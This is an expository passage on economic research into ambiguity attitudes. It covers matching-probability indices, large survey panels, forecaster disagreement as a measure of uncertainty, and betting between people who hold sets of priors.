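Several large surveys ask people to bet both for and against the same event, with real prizes. Many of the bets are on real-world events, such as a rise in the stock market, about which people have their own beliefs. Someone who turns down a bet on rising share prices may dislike the unclear odds or may expect prices to fall. To compare attitudes to ambiguity, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on what each person expects.

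### Measuring attitude without knowing belief

The measure uses matching probabilities, the known chances of winning that people find as good as the ambiguous bets. A survey might ask whether the respondent would rather win a prize if share prices rise or if a wheel of fortune stops on its winning half. If the respondent prefers the wheel, the survey makes its winning section smaller and asks again, and so on until the two options seem about equally good. Both options pay the same prize, so the respondent's feelings about money and ordinary risk don't affect the matching probability.

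Suppose a respondent matches a bet on rising prices to a known 45% chance of winning, and a bet against rising prices to a known 35% chance. Her answers sum to 80%, whereas those of someone with an exact belief would sum to 100%. The shortfall averages 10 percentage points per bet, so her *aversion index* is 0.10. If she came to think a rise more likely and changed her answers to 60% and 20%, the index would stay the same. A negative index means the respondent likes ambiguity.

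People also tend to treat likely and unlikely events too much alike, which economists call *insensitivity*. Measuring it requires events that differ in likelihood. Aurélien Baillon and co-authors developed a method that divides the possible results into three and asks about each result and its opposite. In the table, an invented respondent bets on what Dutch share prices will do over six months.

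| Result | Her best estimate | Match for the result | Match for its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of more than 10% | 20% | 25% | 55% |
| Fall of more than 5% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Anything in between | 50% | 40% | 40% |

She values a bet on a large rise at more than her own estimate of its chance, and a bet against a large rise at much less than the 80% she thinks it deserves. With *m*(*E*) for the match for a result and *m*(not *E*) for the match for its opposite, her indices are:

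- aversion: *A* = ½ × (1 − average *m*(*E*) − average *m*(not *E*)) = ½ × (1 − 0.317 − 0.483) = 0.10
- insensitivity: *I* = 1 − (sum of *m*(not *E*) − sum of *m*(*E*)) = 1 − (1.45 − 0.95) = 0.50

If someone has an exact belief, their matches for the three results sum to 1 and their matches for the opposites sum to 2, so both indices are zero whatever the belief is. The population view therefore predicts that everyone will score zero on both, apart from errors.

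Maxmin can't explain this respondent's choices either. Her matching probabilities for a large rise and a large fall add up to 55%, but her matching probability for a bet that wins on either is only 40%. Under maxmin it would be at least 55%, because the lowest probability that one or the other happens is never below the sum of their separate lowest probabilities.

Alpha-maxmin can explain her answers. In one version, *I* is the width of the range of chances a person considers for each event, so she would think a large fall has a chance of between 15% and 65%. If she puts 70% of the weight on the worst case, she values the bet at 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 65 = 30%, as in the table. *A* then equals *I* times the amount by which the weight on the worst case exceeds one half. Economists who accept this version use *I* as a measure of perceived ambiguity. But a respondent who isn't paying attention and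 matches every bet to 50% gets an *I* of 1, the same as someone who thinks any probability is possible.

### One colour and 3,258 Americans

*Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier survey that used a simpler question. In the spring of 2012, the researchers asked 3,258 members of the American Life Panel, an online panel that represents the US population, to choose between a box with 50 purple and 50 orange balls and a box with an unknown mix. Respondents won $15 if they drew a purple ball. Among those who finished without rushing, 52% chose the known box, 38% chose the unknown one and 10% were indifferent. Further questions measured each person's matching probability, which averaged 48.2%, only 1.8 points below one half, but had a standard deviation of 21.3 points.

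Because purple was always the winning color, these answers don't separate people's attitudes to ambiguity from their beliefs about how likely purple was. If each person had an exact probability for purple, and these probabilities varied around one half, the figures could be much the same.

A follow-up survey of 500 people makes it unlikely that exact beliefs explain the whole spread in the main survey. Dimmock and colleagues let half of them choose the winning colour, mainly to check whether people suspected a rigged box. The average match was 47.9% with a choice of colour and 45.9% without, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. If exact beliefs explained the whole spread, people with a choice would have picked the colour they thought more likely, and their average match would have been about 67%, assuming a bell-shaped spread of beliefs, instead of 47.9%.

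Attitudes to the boxes also predicted how people invested. Dimmock and colleagues found that people whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points less likely to own shares, after adjusting for wealth, education, risk aversion and other characteristics. The overall ownership rate was 23%. People with higher ambiguity aversion were also less likely to own foreign shares, but more likely to own shares in the company they worked for. Dislike of unclear odds fits this pattern better than general pessimism or dislike of risk, because employees usually know more about their own company than about others. Pessimism or dislike of risk would make all of these shares less appealing.

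The measure was noisy, though. When the known box was 10 points better than the level a respondent had judged equal to the unknown box, 30.4% still chose the unknown box. When it was 10 points worse, 14.0% still chose the known one.

### Variation that nobody can explain

The noise was even more noticeable in *Off the charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018), which tested 2,939 students in 30 countries to see whether ambiguity aversion is universal. Students put a cash value on bets with known odds and on similar bets with unknown odds. A student who valued a chance of winning €20 at €8 with known odds and €7 with unknown odds had an ambiguity premium of €1 out of €20, or 5%.

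Students in every country were ambiguity averse on average for gains, but much less so for losses. A few economic characteristics explained much of the difference between countries, but the best model explained only 3% of the variation between individuals. L'Haridon and colleagues also tried to explain why the same student responded differently to different bets. The features of the bets explained 10% to 19% of this variation, compared with about 75% when the odds were known.

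L'Haridon and colleagues suggest that the unexplained differences between students could be noise or a trait unrelated to anything they recorded. Their method adds to the noise, because each premium is the difference between two valuations and so contains the errors in both. When a survey measures people only once, it is hard to distinguish an unusual trait from a random answer, since neither has much to do with age, sex or field of study.

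Stahl (2014), in *Heterogeneity of Ambiguity Preferences*, questioned the usual practice of fitting a *representative agent*, an imaginary person whose preferences stand in for everyone's. The vast majority of Stahl's participants weren't significantly ambiguity averse, and a significant proportion made choices consistent with expected utility. This doesn't show that the majority were neutral, because a test based on one person's choices can miss mild aversion. A group can also be averse on average when few of its members are clearly averse. In *Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Predict the Ambiguity Premium in an Ellsberg-Urns Experiment*, 73 people priced a bet at an average of 7.87 points with known odds and 7.27 with unknown odds, but the most common difference between a person's two prices was zero, and the differences ranged from −6.5 to 8.

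These results count against the representative agent, but not against single-agent models fitted to each person separately.

### Asking the same people six times

Separating a trait from noise requires measuring the same people more than once. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) surveyed 2,177 people from a representative Dutch panel up to six times between November 2018 and May 2021. Each time, people made choices about seven events involving the Amsterdam stock index, with a €20 prize.

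On average, respondents valued a bet on a rise of more than 10% the same as a bet with a known 36% chance of winning, and did the same for a bet on a fall of more than 5%. But they matched a bet that won in either case to a known chance of only 42%, which shows strong insensitivity. Aversion was milder, as the average matches for an event and its opposite summed to between 88% and 98%, depending on the event.

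Many answers were clearly mistakes. In each wave, 55% of people at least once valued a bet on one event more than a bet on a broader event that included it, such as a bet on a rise of more than 10% over a bet on a rise of any size. They did this more often when they thought the two events had been about equally common in the past, as we would expect if they were making mistakes on close comparisons.

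Errors like these can look like ambiguity. Someone who answers at random gives every event about the same match on average, which pushes *I* towards 1. When von Gaudecker and colleagues calculated the indices directly, *I* was above 1 for a quarter of the sample, although a range of probabilities can't be wider than 1. Their main method therefore estimates the typical size of a person's errors alongside the two indices, which brings the average *I* down to 0.58.

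They then used an algorithm to sort people into four types. The table's last three columns show how often each type would bet on an event rather than on a wheel of fortune with the same chance of winning, when they think that chance is 25%, 50% or 75%.

| Type | Share of people | *A* | *I* | Typical error | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near neutral | 30% | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 70% | 50% | 31% |
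| Ambiguity averse | 27% | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 58% | 15% | 1% |
| Ambiguity seeking | 23% | −0.05 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 93% | 64% | 24% |
| High noise | 20% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 60% | 45% | 30% |

Someone with an exact belief would be indifferent in all three cases. The near-neutral type comes closest, but even these people prefer to bet on the event when it is unlikely and on the wheel when the event is likely. They are also the most educated of the types and the best with numbers.

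People of the high-noise type are the oldest, averaging 65, and the least numerate. They valued a narrower event above a broader one in 25% of comparisons, about twice as often as the other types. Their average *A* is a poor measure of their attitude to ambiguity, and a short survey could easily classify the same person as ambiguity averse one year and ambiguity seeking the next.

The other types are also only rough summaries. People vary widely around each type's average, and the number of types is partly a matter of convenience. With three types instead of four, the members of the ambiguity-seeking group join the other types. With five or eight, the extra types mostly fall between the original four.

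### What stability over time shows

The attitudes look fairly stable over time once random errors in people's answers are corrected for. Before correction, the correlation between the first three waves and the last three was 0.25 for aversion (*A*) and 0.36 for insensitivity (*I*), about as large as in similar surveys of risk aversion. Random errors weaken these correlations, so von Gaudecker and colleagues used a person's answers in one wave to filter out the errors in another. After this correction, a difference of 10 points between two people's aversion in the early waves predicted a difference of about 9.5 points in the later ones. The result for insensitivity was similar.

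Any one survey is still unreliable, because a correlation of 0.25 implies that only about a quarter of the variation in *A* within a wave is lasting, though that part hardly drifts. The rest could be mistakes or real changes of attitude that fade before the next wave six months later. The correction treats both as error.

The stability of *A* is hard to reconcile with the population view. Beliefs cancel out of *A*, so lasting optimism or pessimism about shares can't make it stable. Exact beliefs that change between questions can't either, because they would make a person's matches sum to more than 100% about as often as to less. Someone with a high *A* in one wave would then be no more likely than anyone else to have a high *A* in the next.

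A stable *A* is therefore evidence of an individual trait, but the trait need not be a dislike of unknown odds. A habit of choosing the wheel whenever a question is confusing would also make *A* stable. Von Gaudecker and colleagues removed people who rushed and gave the same kind of answer every time, but people with milder habits could remain. In data from outside the survey, the ambiguity-averse type was 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral type to own risky investments, and still 8 points less likely after adjusting for wealth, education, risk aversion and numeracy. There is no obvious reason why a habit of answering questions about wheels in a certain way would predict who owns such investments.

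### Attitudes that carry over and ambiguity that doesn't

In November 2019, von Gaudecker and colleagues also asked about temperatures in the coming winter. After correcting for errors, a person's aversion to ambiguity about shares predicted their aversion to ambiguity about temperatures almost one for one. For insensitivity, a 10-point difference in *I* for shares predicted a difference of only about 6 points for temperatures.

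They compare this with a spring 2018 survey of 295 Dutch investors, which covered the Amsterdam index, a world share index, Bitcoin and a familiar company. Only 55% of the investors could name a listed company they knew, so the rest answered questions about Philips, a well-known Dutch electronics brand. Investors who disliked ambiguity about one asset tended to dislike it about the others, with correlations from 0.62 to 0.74. A single underlying factor accounted for 77% of the variation in aversion. Perceived ambiguity, measured by *I*, varied more from asset to asset, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.55. It averaged 0.64 for the familiar company and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other assets. Investors who knew more about finance perceived less ambiguity but weren't significantly less averse to it.

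The investors answered all the questions in one sitting, so a passing mood or a habitual way of answering could have raised the correlations. The comparison between shares and temperatures is less prone to this problem because the correction used answers from other waves. The investors' results on perceived ambiguity also exclude impossible values of *I*. When those values were included, error accounted for 75% of the variation in *I*.

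Both surveys fit the smooth model, in which a taste for ambiguity belongs to the person, while the amount of ambiguity depends on what the person knows about the subject. They also weaken the view that ambiguity is only disagreement between people, because an investor can perceive a lot of ambiguity about Bitcoin and less about a familiar company even if nobody tells her what other investors think about either.

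### The average person

A representative agent based on the American survey would match the unknown box to a known box with a 48.2% chance of winning. Offered a known box with 45 winning balls out of 100, this agent would choose the unknown box, which suggests that everyone would. But if people's matches follow a bell curve with the spread that Dimmock and colleagues found, about 44% would choose the known box. Only one respondent in ten was indifferent between the boxes. The average is close to neutral because people who dislike ambiguity and people who like it nearly cancel out.

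A better representative agent would make errors, as real people do. When both options have an even chance, an agent with the average aversion and typical error in the Dutch panel would choose the event over the wheel about 42% of the time. This is close to the rate for the four types together, which is about 43%.

Averaging people together hides who makes which choice. The average person would accept the bet on some occasions and refuse it on others. But in the panel, the ambiguity-averse type would refuse it 85% of the time, while the ambiguity-seeking type would accept it 64% of the time. A pension provider would want to know whether the same savers avoid shares every year or different savers avoid them each time, which it can't learn from the average.

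Averages can also hide relationships between traits. Some surveys have found that people who dislike ambiguity also dislike risk, and others have found the opposite. In the Dutch panel, *A* and risk aversion were unrelated after adjusting for other characteristics. But the near-neutral type was less averse to risk than the types on either side of it, a pattern that a straight line can't show. Findings on income and wealth also conflict. *Comparing descriptive and theoretical models of decision-making under uncertainty* links higher household income to more ambiguity aversion, while the ambiguity-averse type in the Dutch panel had the least savings.

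Using a representative agent is likely to cause the biggest errors when the amount of ambiguity changes. Suppose better information makes the odds of an investment clear without changing anyone's best estimate of 50%. The average ambiguity-averse person would now value the investment like a known 50% chance instead of a known 35% chance, and might start to buy. The average ambiguity-seeking person would value it at 50% instead of about 55%, and might sell. A representative agent with the panel's average aversion would go from 46.5% to 50%, a small change that describes neither group. These opposing reactions also affect prices. Dimmock and colleagues calculate that ambiguity adds 0.3 percentage points to the extra return on shares when attitudes vary, compared with 0.5 points when one averse agent represents everybody.

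## Forecasters' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Economists who study booms and recessions want to know how unsure people are about the economy each quarter. Surveys that measure ambiguity with bets are too recent and too rare to show this for past decades, but many surveys have long asked professional forecasters for a single best guess of next year's growth or inflation. Researchers therefore often use the spread of these guesses, the forecasters' *disagreement*, as a stand-in for uncertainty. Doing so means assuming that people are less sure when half the forecasters expect growth of 1% and half expect 3% than when every forecaster expects 2%.

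This treats the single-agent and population views as interchangeable, since it uses differences between people to measure doubt within one person.

### A household that listens to experts

Cosmin Ilut and Martin Schneider used forecasters' disagreement to measure ambiguity in a model of the US business cycle. In the model, one household represents everybody. It is unsure about productivity, which is how much the economy can produce with given amounts of labour and capital. The household thinks the average productivity shock could be anywhere from −*a* to *a* and, following maxmin, plans for −*a*. When ambiguity rises, *a* rises, and the household acts as if it had received bad news about productivity, even though productivity hasn't changed and later shocks aren't bad on average.

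In a simplified version from their survey of the field, Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, derive a formula for hours worked:

log hours = constant − (1/γ − 1) · (*a* + ½γσ²)

Here σ² is the ordinary variance of productivity, and γ measures how much the household dislikes uneven consumption. If γ is ½, worsening the worst case by one percentage point cuts hours by about 1%, because work seems less worthwhile. If γ is above 1, the household works more instead, to protect itself against a bad year.

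Nobody can observe *a* directly. In an early draft of *Ambiguous Business Cycles*, Ilut and Schneider (2012) inferred it from output, consumption and other series, and used forecasts only as an outside check. The model implied a range of growth forecasts similar in size to the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The two ranges were also positively correlated, although forecasters disagreed much more in the late 1980s than the model implied. This is fairly weak support for reading disagreement as ambiguity, because anything that rises in recessions would correlate with the model's *a*.

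The published version of *Ambiguous Business Cycles* (Ilut and Schneider, 2014) includes the forecasts in the estimation itself. Changes in productivity and in confidence about it together explained roughly two thirds of the business-cycle movements in the main economic aggregates. Confidence accounted for about 70% of that, so nearly half of the movements came from changes in ambiguity, as measured partly by how much forecasters disagreed.

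Ilut and Schneider reason that experts who disagree are probably unsure which model of the economy is right. Their review gives the example of climate models that assign very different probabilities to the sea rising more than a foot by 2050. Suppose these probabilities average one third, and then new evidence brings every model's estimate to one third. Somebody who only averages the models would value flood insurance the same as before. Ilut and Schneider think it is at least as natural that the agreement would make people more confident and less cautious.

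In one model, the household samples experts' opinions before it makes decisions, and loses confidence when the experts disagree. Its range of beliefs widens with the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the experts' output forecasts. The household is therefore much like the chair who goes by her most pessimistic expert. On this account, disagreement between forecasters *causes* ambiguity in the household, however sure each forecaster is.

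That explanation is coherent, but it works only if ordinary households hear about the disagreement and don't just average the forecasts. The experiments with conflicting experts suggest that listeners often do become more cautious, but not always by as much as when the experts share an imprecise estimate.

Causation could also run the other way, from ambiguity to disagreement. Pei (2024), in *Pessimism, Disagreement and Economic Fluctuations*, studies households' own expectations, which become more pessimistic and more dispersed in recessions. In Pei's model, an increase in ambiguity causes both changes. If so, disagreement could still serve as a rough measure of ambiguity, provided that nothing else causes people to disagree.

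### Adding up the variances

A few lines of algebra separate disagreement from individual uncertainty. Suppose forecaster *i* reports a full probability distribution for next year's inflation, with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². To pool the forecasts with equal weights, pick a forecaster at random and draw a number *X* from that forecaster's distribution. The mean of *X* is the average of the individual means, which we can call *m*. The average of *X*² for forecaster *i* is σᵢ² + μᵢ², so

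Var(*X*) = average of (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − *m*² = average of σᵢ² + average of (μᵢ − *m*)²

The first term is the average forecaster's own uncertainty and the second is disagreement. (With a win-or-lose bet, by contrast, spreading out the chance of winning leaves the total variance unchanged.)

Here are three pairs of forecasters with the same pooled variance:

| Means | Each forecaster's variance | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Pooled variance |
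|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.59 and 3.41 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The forecasters in the last row are each completely certain, and those in the second agree about everything. Somebody who sees only the pooled variance can't tell the two groups apart. The shape of the pooled distribution doesn't always help either. For example, if the forecasters in the first row both report bell curves, their pool has a single, rather flat peak at 2.

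The formula is true by arithmetic, whatever the forecasters believe, so it can't show whether disagreement and individual uncertainty rise and fall together. Disagreement could double while each forecaster's own variance stayed the same.

### When disagreement works as a stand-in

In 2010, Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng worked out when the two should move together. They split each forecaster's error into a part that everyone shares, because it comes from shocks that hit the economy after the forecasts are in, and a part that belongs to that forecaster alone. If *x* is the outcome and *f*ᵢ the forecast, then

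*x* − *f*ᵢ = *c* + *e*ᵢ

where *c* is the common part and *e*ᵢ the private part. If the parts are independent, the variance of a forecaster's error is Var(*c*) + Var(*e*). The common part doesn't make the forecasts differ from each other, so disagreement equals Var(*e*), and

uncertainty = disagreement + variance of future common shocks

Disagreement is a good guide to changes in uncertainty as long as the variance of common shocks stays about the same. It is a worse guide when the economy becomes more or less volatile, which is often when economists most want to measure uncertainty. The forecast horizon also matters, because common shocks accumulate. Suppose disagreement is 0.3 at every horizon and each quarter adds common shocks with a variance of 0.1. Disagreement then makes up 75% of total uncertainty one quarter ahead (0.3 of 0.4), but only 27% eight quarters ahead (0.3 of 1.1).

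Mistakes that forecasters share have the same effect as common shocks, and they can make disagreement fall while uncertainty rises. Suppose all forecasters start from the same estimate of inflation, 2% with a variance of 1, and each then receives a private report whose error also has a variance of 1. By Bayes' rule, each gives half the weight to the report. Measured as variances, their uncertainty is 0.5 and their disagreement is 0.25. If the reports' error variance rises to 4, each forecaster gives the report only a fifth of the weight and relies more on the shared estimate, so disagreement falls to 0.16 while uncertainty rises to 0.8.

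Lahiri and Sheng's formula counts disagreement as part of individual uncertainty, whereas the pooled variance adds disagreement on top of it. Both are correct, but they measure different things. If private errors and common shocks each have a variance of 1, a well-calibrated forecaster reports a variance of 2, disagreement is 1, and the pooled variance is 3. Averaging the best guesses of many such forecasters would cancel out the private errors, leaving a variance of about 1.

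A household that samples experts can't tell from the spread of their best guesses whether it has a reason to lose confidence. If the experts differ only because of independent private errors, the household can remove that uncertainty by listening to enough of them. It has a reason to lose confidence only if they differ for a deeper reason, such as using rival models that averaging can't reconcile.

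### Tests on the European survey

A few surveys ask forecasters for probabilities as well as a best guess, so researchers can directly test how well disagreement between forecasters measures their uncertainty. Since 1999, the European Central Bank has asked a panel of forecasters every quarter about growth, inflation and unemployment in the euro area. For each variable, they give a point forecast and a *density forecast*, which divides 100% probability among intervals set by the bank.

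In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the two kinds of answers in surveys from 1999 to 2011, which averaged about 44 to 51 usable responses per quarter. They measured uncertainty by subtracting the variance of the point forecasts from the variance of the pooled density (the formula above, which they credit to Kenneth Wallis), and also by taking the median width of the individual densities. They found only a very weak relationship between uncertainty and disagreement. The subtraction assumes that each point forecast is the mean of that person's density, but in a 2008 questionnaire only about 75% of the panel said that theirs was.

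Averages across a panel could hide a relationship between uncertainty and disagreement that exists for each person. Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, therefore scored each forecaster separately on both, using data from the start of 1999 to the third quarter of 2017. A forecaster's uncertainty is the interquartile range of their density forecast. Their disagreement is the average distance between their point forecast and everyone else's. If three people forecast 1%, 2% and 4%, their disagreement scores are 2, 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

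The scores differ greatly in how much of their variation depends on the quarter and how much depends on the respondent. The table gives both shares for each score.

| Variable | Disagreement: quarter | Disagreement: person | Uncertainty: quarter | Uncertainty: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 44.0% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 47.7% |
| Inflation | 28.7% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 45.8% |
| Unemployment | 36.2% | 7.7% | 11.7% | 39.2% |

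Disagreement mostly rises and falls for all forecasters at once, while uncertainty is more like a personal trait. Of the forecasters in the quarter of the panel most uncertain about growth, 75% were still in that quarter in the next survey. Of those in the quarter that disagreed most, 33% stayed in it, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

Personal disagreement explained 0.6% of the variation in personal uncertainty about growth, 0.5% for inflation and 0.1% for unemployment. Once Rich and Tracy allowed for differences between quarters and between people, disagreement explained almost none of the variation.

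These percentages somewhat exaggerate how poorly disagreement measures uncertainty. Macroeconomists want to track uncertainty over time, but changes over time account for only 8% of the variation in uncertainty about growth. By a rough calculation from the table, even if average uncertainty had been perfectly correlated with average disagreement, disagreement would have explained only about 3.5% of the variation in personal uncertainty (0.080 × 0.440). The actual figure of 0.6% is still far below that, and the earlier study, which did compare averages over time, also found a very weak relationship.

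Rich and Tracy also tried a measure of disagreement that compares whole densities, so two people can disagree about the spread or shape of the outcomes even if their best guesses match. It explained more of the variation in uncertainty, between 4.8% and 9.8% depending on the variable, though this fell to between 0.5% and 2.6% after they allowed for differences between quarters and people. Part of this stronger link may be automatic, because someone whose density is much wider than everyone else's will count as both very uncertain and in disagreement with the panel. The measure also requires density forecasts, which researchers could use to measure uncertainty directly.

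In the European data, forecasters' disagreement jumped during the financial crisis and then came down again. Their uncertainty jumped less, but among the more uncertain forecasters it kept rising afterwards and hadn't returned to its old level by 2017. An economist who relied on disagreement would probably miss this later rise and conclude that the loss of confidence was sharp and short.

*The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) found that forecasters who disagreed more with the rest of the panel made less accurate forecasts and later revised them by more. Forecasters who reported more uncertainty didn't make less accurate point forecasts, and they revised their density forecasts by less. This fits Lahiri and Sheng's account, in which a forecast far from the others probably contains a large private error. It also suggests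 that forecasters don't know when they are making such an error, since they would otherwise report more uncertainty.

### Calm periods, crises and other countries

Results from other surveys vary. Using the US survey, a 1987 study found a modest positive link between disagreement and uncertainty, and a 2003 study found a stronger one, but Rich and Tracy found a very weak one in 2010. They also criticised the 2003 study for fitting bell curves to the forecasts of people who had assigned probability to only one or two intervals.

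Lahiri and Sheng's formula might reconcile some of these results, if the studies covered periods with different amounts of volatility. When they tested it on the US survey, they found that disagreement and uncertainty moved together meaningfully only when volatility was low. But results from the Bank of England's survey suggest the opposite. In 2008, Gianna Boero, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis found little support for using disagreement to measure uncertainty. They then found a strong correlation when they added the crisis years, mostly because both series jumped when the crisis began. They concluded that large changes in disagreement are a useful sign of changes in uncertainty, but small ones are not.

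In the European data, Rich and Tracy compared the calm years of 1999–2007 with the more volatile 2010–2017. For growth, disagreement between point forecasts had a statistically significant link with uncertainty only in the calm years, as Lahiri and Sheng would predict. Even then, it explained only 0.6% of the variation, and for inflation and unemployment the link wasn't significant in either period. The comparison leaves out 2008 and 2009, so it can't test the British finding about the start of the crisis. A large jump in disagreement may well signal that uncertainty has risen, but the evidence gives little reason to trust smaller changes.

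### Trouble with the intervals

All these tests depend on how accurately the densities describe forecasters' beliefs. Forecasters find it hard to put exact numbers on their probabilities, and the survey's intervals limit what they can express. In early 2009, the lowest interval for euro-area growth was "−1% or less", and many forecasters put most of their probability there. This made them look unusually certain during a deep recession. The European Central Bank added lower intervals in the next survey, and Rich and Tracy left the affected answers out of their statistical tests.

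Measured uncertainty also depends on the width of the survey's intervals. Researchers usually assume that probability is spread evenly within an interval, so a forecaster who puts all the probability into an interval one percentage point wide has a measured interquartile range of half a point. If the survey switches to half-point intervals and the forecaster again uses only one, the measured range falls to a quarter of a point, even if the forecaster is no more certain than before.

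Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey Design and Professional Forecasters*, find that changes in interval width caused breaks in measured uncertainty in the US survey, and that most earlier research didn't allow for them. A break unrelated to forecasters' beliefs could easily weaken the measured link between uncertainty and disagreement, or create a false one if disagreement changed at about the same time. The mixed American results are therefore hard to interpret. The European survey has always used the same interval width, so this problem can't explain the weak link there.

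### Asking for a range of probabilities

Even perfect density forecasts would not measure ambiguity. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to each of five intervals is very unsure about inflation but has an exact probability for every interval, just as Anna has an exact probability for red. Another forecaster might be unable to choose between a density centred on 1.5% and one centred on 2.5%. The form has room for only one, so this forecaster might report the average of the two, which could look identical to the first forecaster's answer.

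The tests on density forecasts show that disagreement is a poor measure of *ordinary* uncertainty among forecasters. This undermines the more common argument that experts who disagree must themselves be unsure. The tests don't directly refute Ilut and Schneider's model, where the ambiguity belongs to a household listening to the forecasters. Checking that model would require data on whether and how much households lose confidence when experts disagree.

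Some surveys come closer to measuring ambiguity by letting people answer with a range, such as "between 30% and 50%". Someone with an exact belief has no reason to give a range, except to save effort. In their review, Ilut and Schneider describe a survey by Rüdiger Bachmann and co-authors that asked executives of German manufacturing firms about their own firm's future sales and let them answer this way. In any given quarter, 25% of firms gave ranges, and over four years 70% did so at least once. Ranges became more common during the Greek debt crisis of 2015, especially among exporters. Firms that used statistical analysis were no less likely to give ranges.

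These answers are hard to explain as disagreement between people, because each executive answered alone about a business he or she knew well. But the figures imply that at least 45% of firms gave ranges in some quarters and exact probabilities in others, so the same person may fit the single-agent view at one time and the population view at another. Executives who gave ranges made forecast errors of about the same size as those who gave exact probabilities, so the ranges don't seem to come from people who knew less.

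People also give ranges in household surveys. Ilut and Schneider report that about half of older Americans without dementia perceived ambiguity about whether they would develop it. When asked to suppose that they had dementia, they perceived much less ambiguity about whether they would need long-term care.

A stated range differs from a maxmin set of priors, which also reflects how much the person dislikes ambiguity. Economists can use the ranges to compare ambiguity between people, or in the same person over time, only if they assume that people who act more cautiously also report wider ranges. To test that assumption, researchers would need to ask the same people to state ranges and to choose between bets. Ilut and Schneider call comparing the two methods an important task for future research.

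## Betting and asset markets

People who are sure of different probabilities have a reason to bet with each other, while people who are unsure may refuse either side of the same bet. Trade can therefore distinguish disagreement between people from uncertainty within one person, which a spread of forecasts can't do.

### A bet between two people

One of two states will occur, and two people each own 100 in either state. The first is sure that state 1 has a 40% chance, and the second is sure that it has a 60% chance. Both are risk-averse, with logarithmic utility. They can trade claims that pay 1 in one state and nothing in the other.

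If a claim on either state costs 0.5, each person's wealth is worth 100. Someone with logarithmic utility divides their wealth between the states in proportion to the probabilities they assign, so the first person spends 40 on state 1 and 60 on state 2. That buys 80 claims on state 1 and 120 on state 2.

| | Amount in state 1 | Amount in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First person, sure of 40% | 80 | 120 |
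| Second person, sure of 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The totals match what they started with, so 0.5 is the market price. Each person now values their position as much as a certain 102. But the trade has produced nothing, and it has exposed both people to risk they didn't face before.

Now suppose they follow maxmin, with ranges centred on their old beliefs. The first person thinks the chance of state 1 is between 25% and 55%, and the second thinks it is between 45% and 75%. The first person's worst case when selling a claim on state 1 is a 55% chance of having to pay, so they will sell only above 0.55. The second person's worst case when buying is a 45% chance of collecting, so they will buy only below 0.45. No price suits both. The gap is wider for the reverse trade, since the first would buy only below 0.25 and the second would sell only above 0.75.

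With narrower ranges, 35% to 45% and 55% to 65%, the two people trade at a price of 0.5, but only half as much. The first acts as if the probability were 45% and ends with 90 if the event happens and 110 if it doesn't. Two people who were sure of 45% and 55% would make the same trade, so an outsider can't tell from the trade whether the people who made it had ranges or single probabilities in mind.

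The outsider can learn more from the prices at which a person refuses to trade. Someone sure that state 1 has a 40% chance refuses only at a price of exactly 0.40, while someone with a range of 25% to 55% refuses at every price in that range. This is another form of the test with bets on red and black. For small bets, the unsure person values a bet on state 1 the same as a bet with a known 25% chance of winning, and a bet on state 2 the same as one with a known 45% chance. These chances add up to 70%, and the 30-point shortfall from 100% equals the width of the price range.

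### When nobody gains by betting

*Sharing Beliefs* (Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues, 1999) proves a general version for any number of people and states. The theorem assumes that everyone follows maxmin, is averse to risk, and gives every state a positive probability under every prior. It also assumes *no aggregate uncertainty*, meaning that the group's total wealth is the same in every state, so anyone who takes on risk is betting. If a flood would destroy part of the group's wealth, somebody would have to bear that loss, and people would trade to share it even if they agreed about everything.

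An allocation gives *full insurance* if each person has the same amount in every state. It is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Under these assumptions, the following statements are either all true or all false:

- The people's sets of priors have at least one member in common.
- Every full-insurance allocation is Pareto optimal.
- Every Pareto optimal allocation gives full insurance.
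- At least one full-insurance allocation that leaves everyone with something is Pareto optimal.

So for any position where everyone is safe, a bet can improve on it if, and only if, the sets share no prior.

One half of the proof starts with any allocation in which people bear risk and replaces each person's holdings with their average under the shared prior. This is feasible because the group's total is the same in every state. A person's worst-case expected utility under the old allocation is no higher than their expected utility from it under the shared prior, which is no higher than the utility of receiving the average for certain. So nobody loses from the switch, and anyone who was bearing risk gains.

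For the other half, suppose that two people's sets of priors don't overlap. Some odds then lie between the sets, and if the two people take opposite sides of a bet at those odds, each has a positive expected payoff under all of their own priors. If the stakes are small enough, risk aversion can't outweigh this gain.

With three people, every two sets of priors can overlap even though no prior is in all three. Suppose Ida thinks state A is at least 5 percentage points more likely than B, Jon thinks B is at least 5 points more likely than C, and Kim thinks C is at least 5 points more likely than A. Any two could be right together, so no two will bet with each other, but the three can't all be right. Kim could agree to pay Ida 1 in state A, Ida to pay Jon 1 in state B, and Jon to pay Kim 1 in state C. Each then expects to gain at least 0.05 under every prior they consider. Billot and colleagues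 needed a new geometric theorem to show that a bet of this kind always exists.

People with exact beliefs share a prior only if their beliefs are identical, so any disagreement gives them a reason to bet. Billot and colleagues point out that people disagree about many events they could bet on, yet bets are relatively rare. They take this as evidence against exact beliefs.

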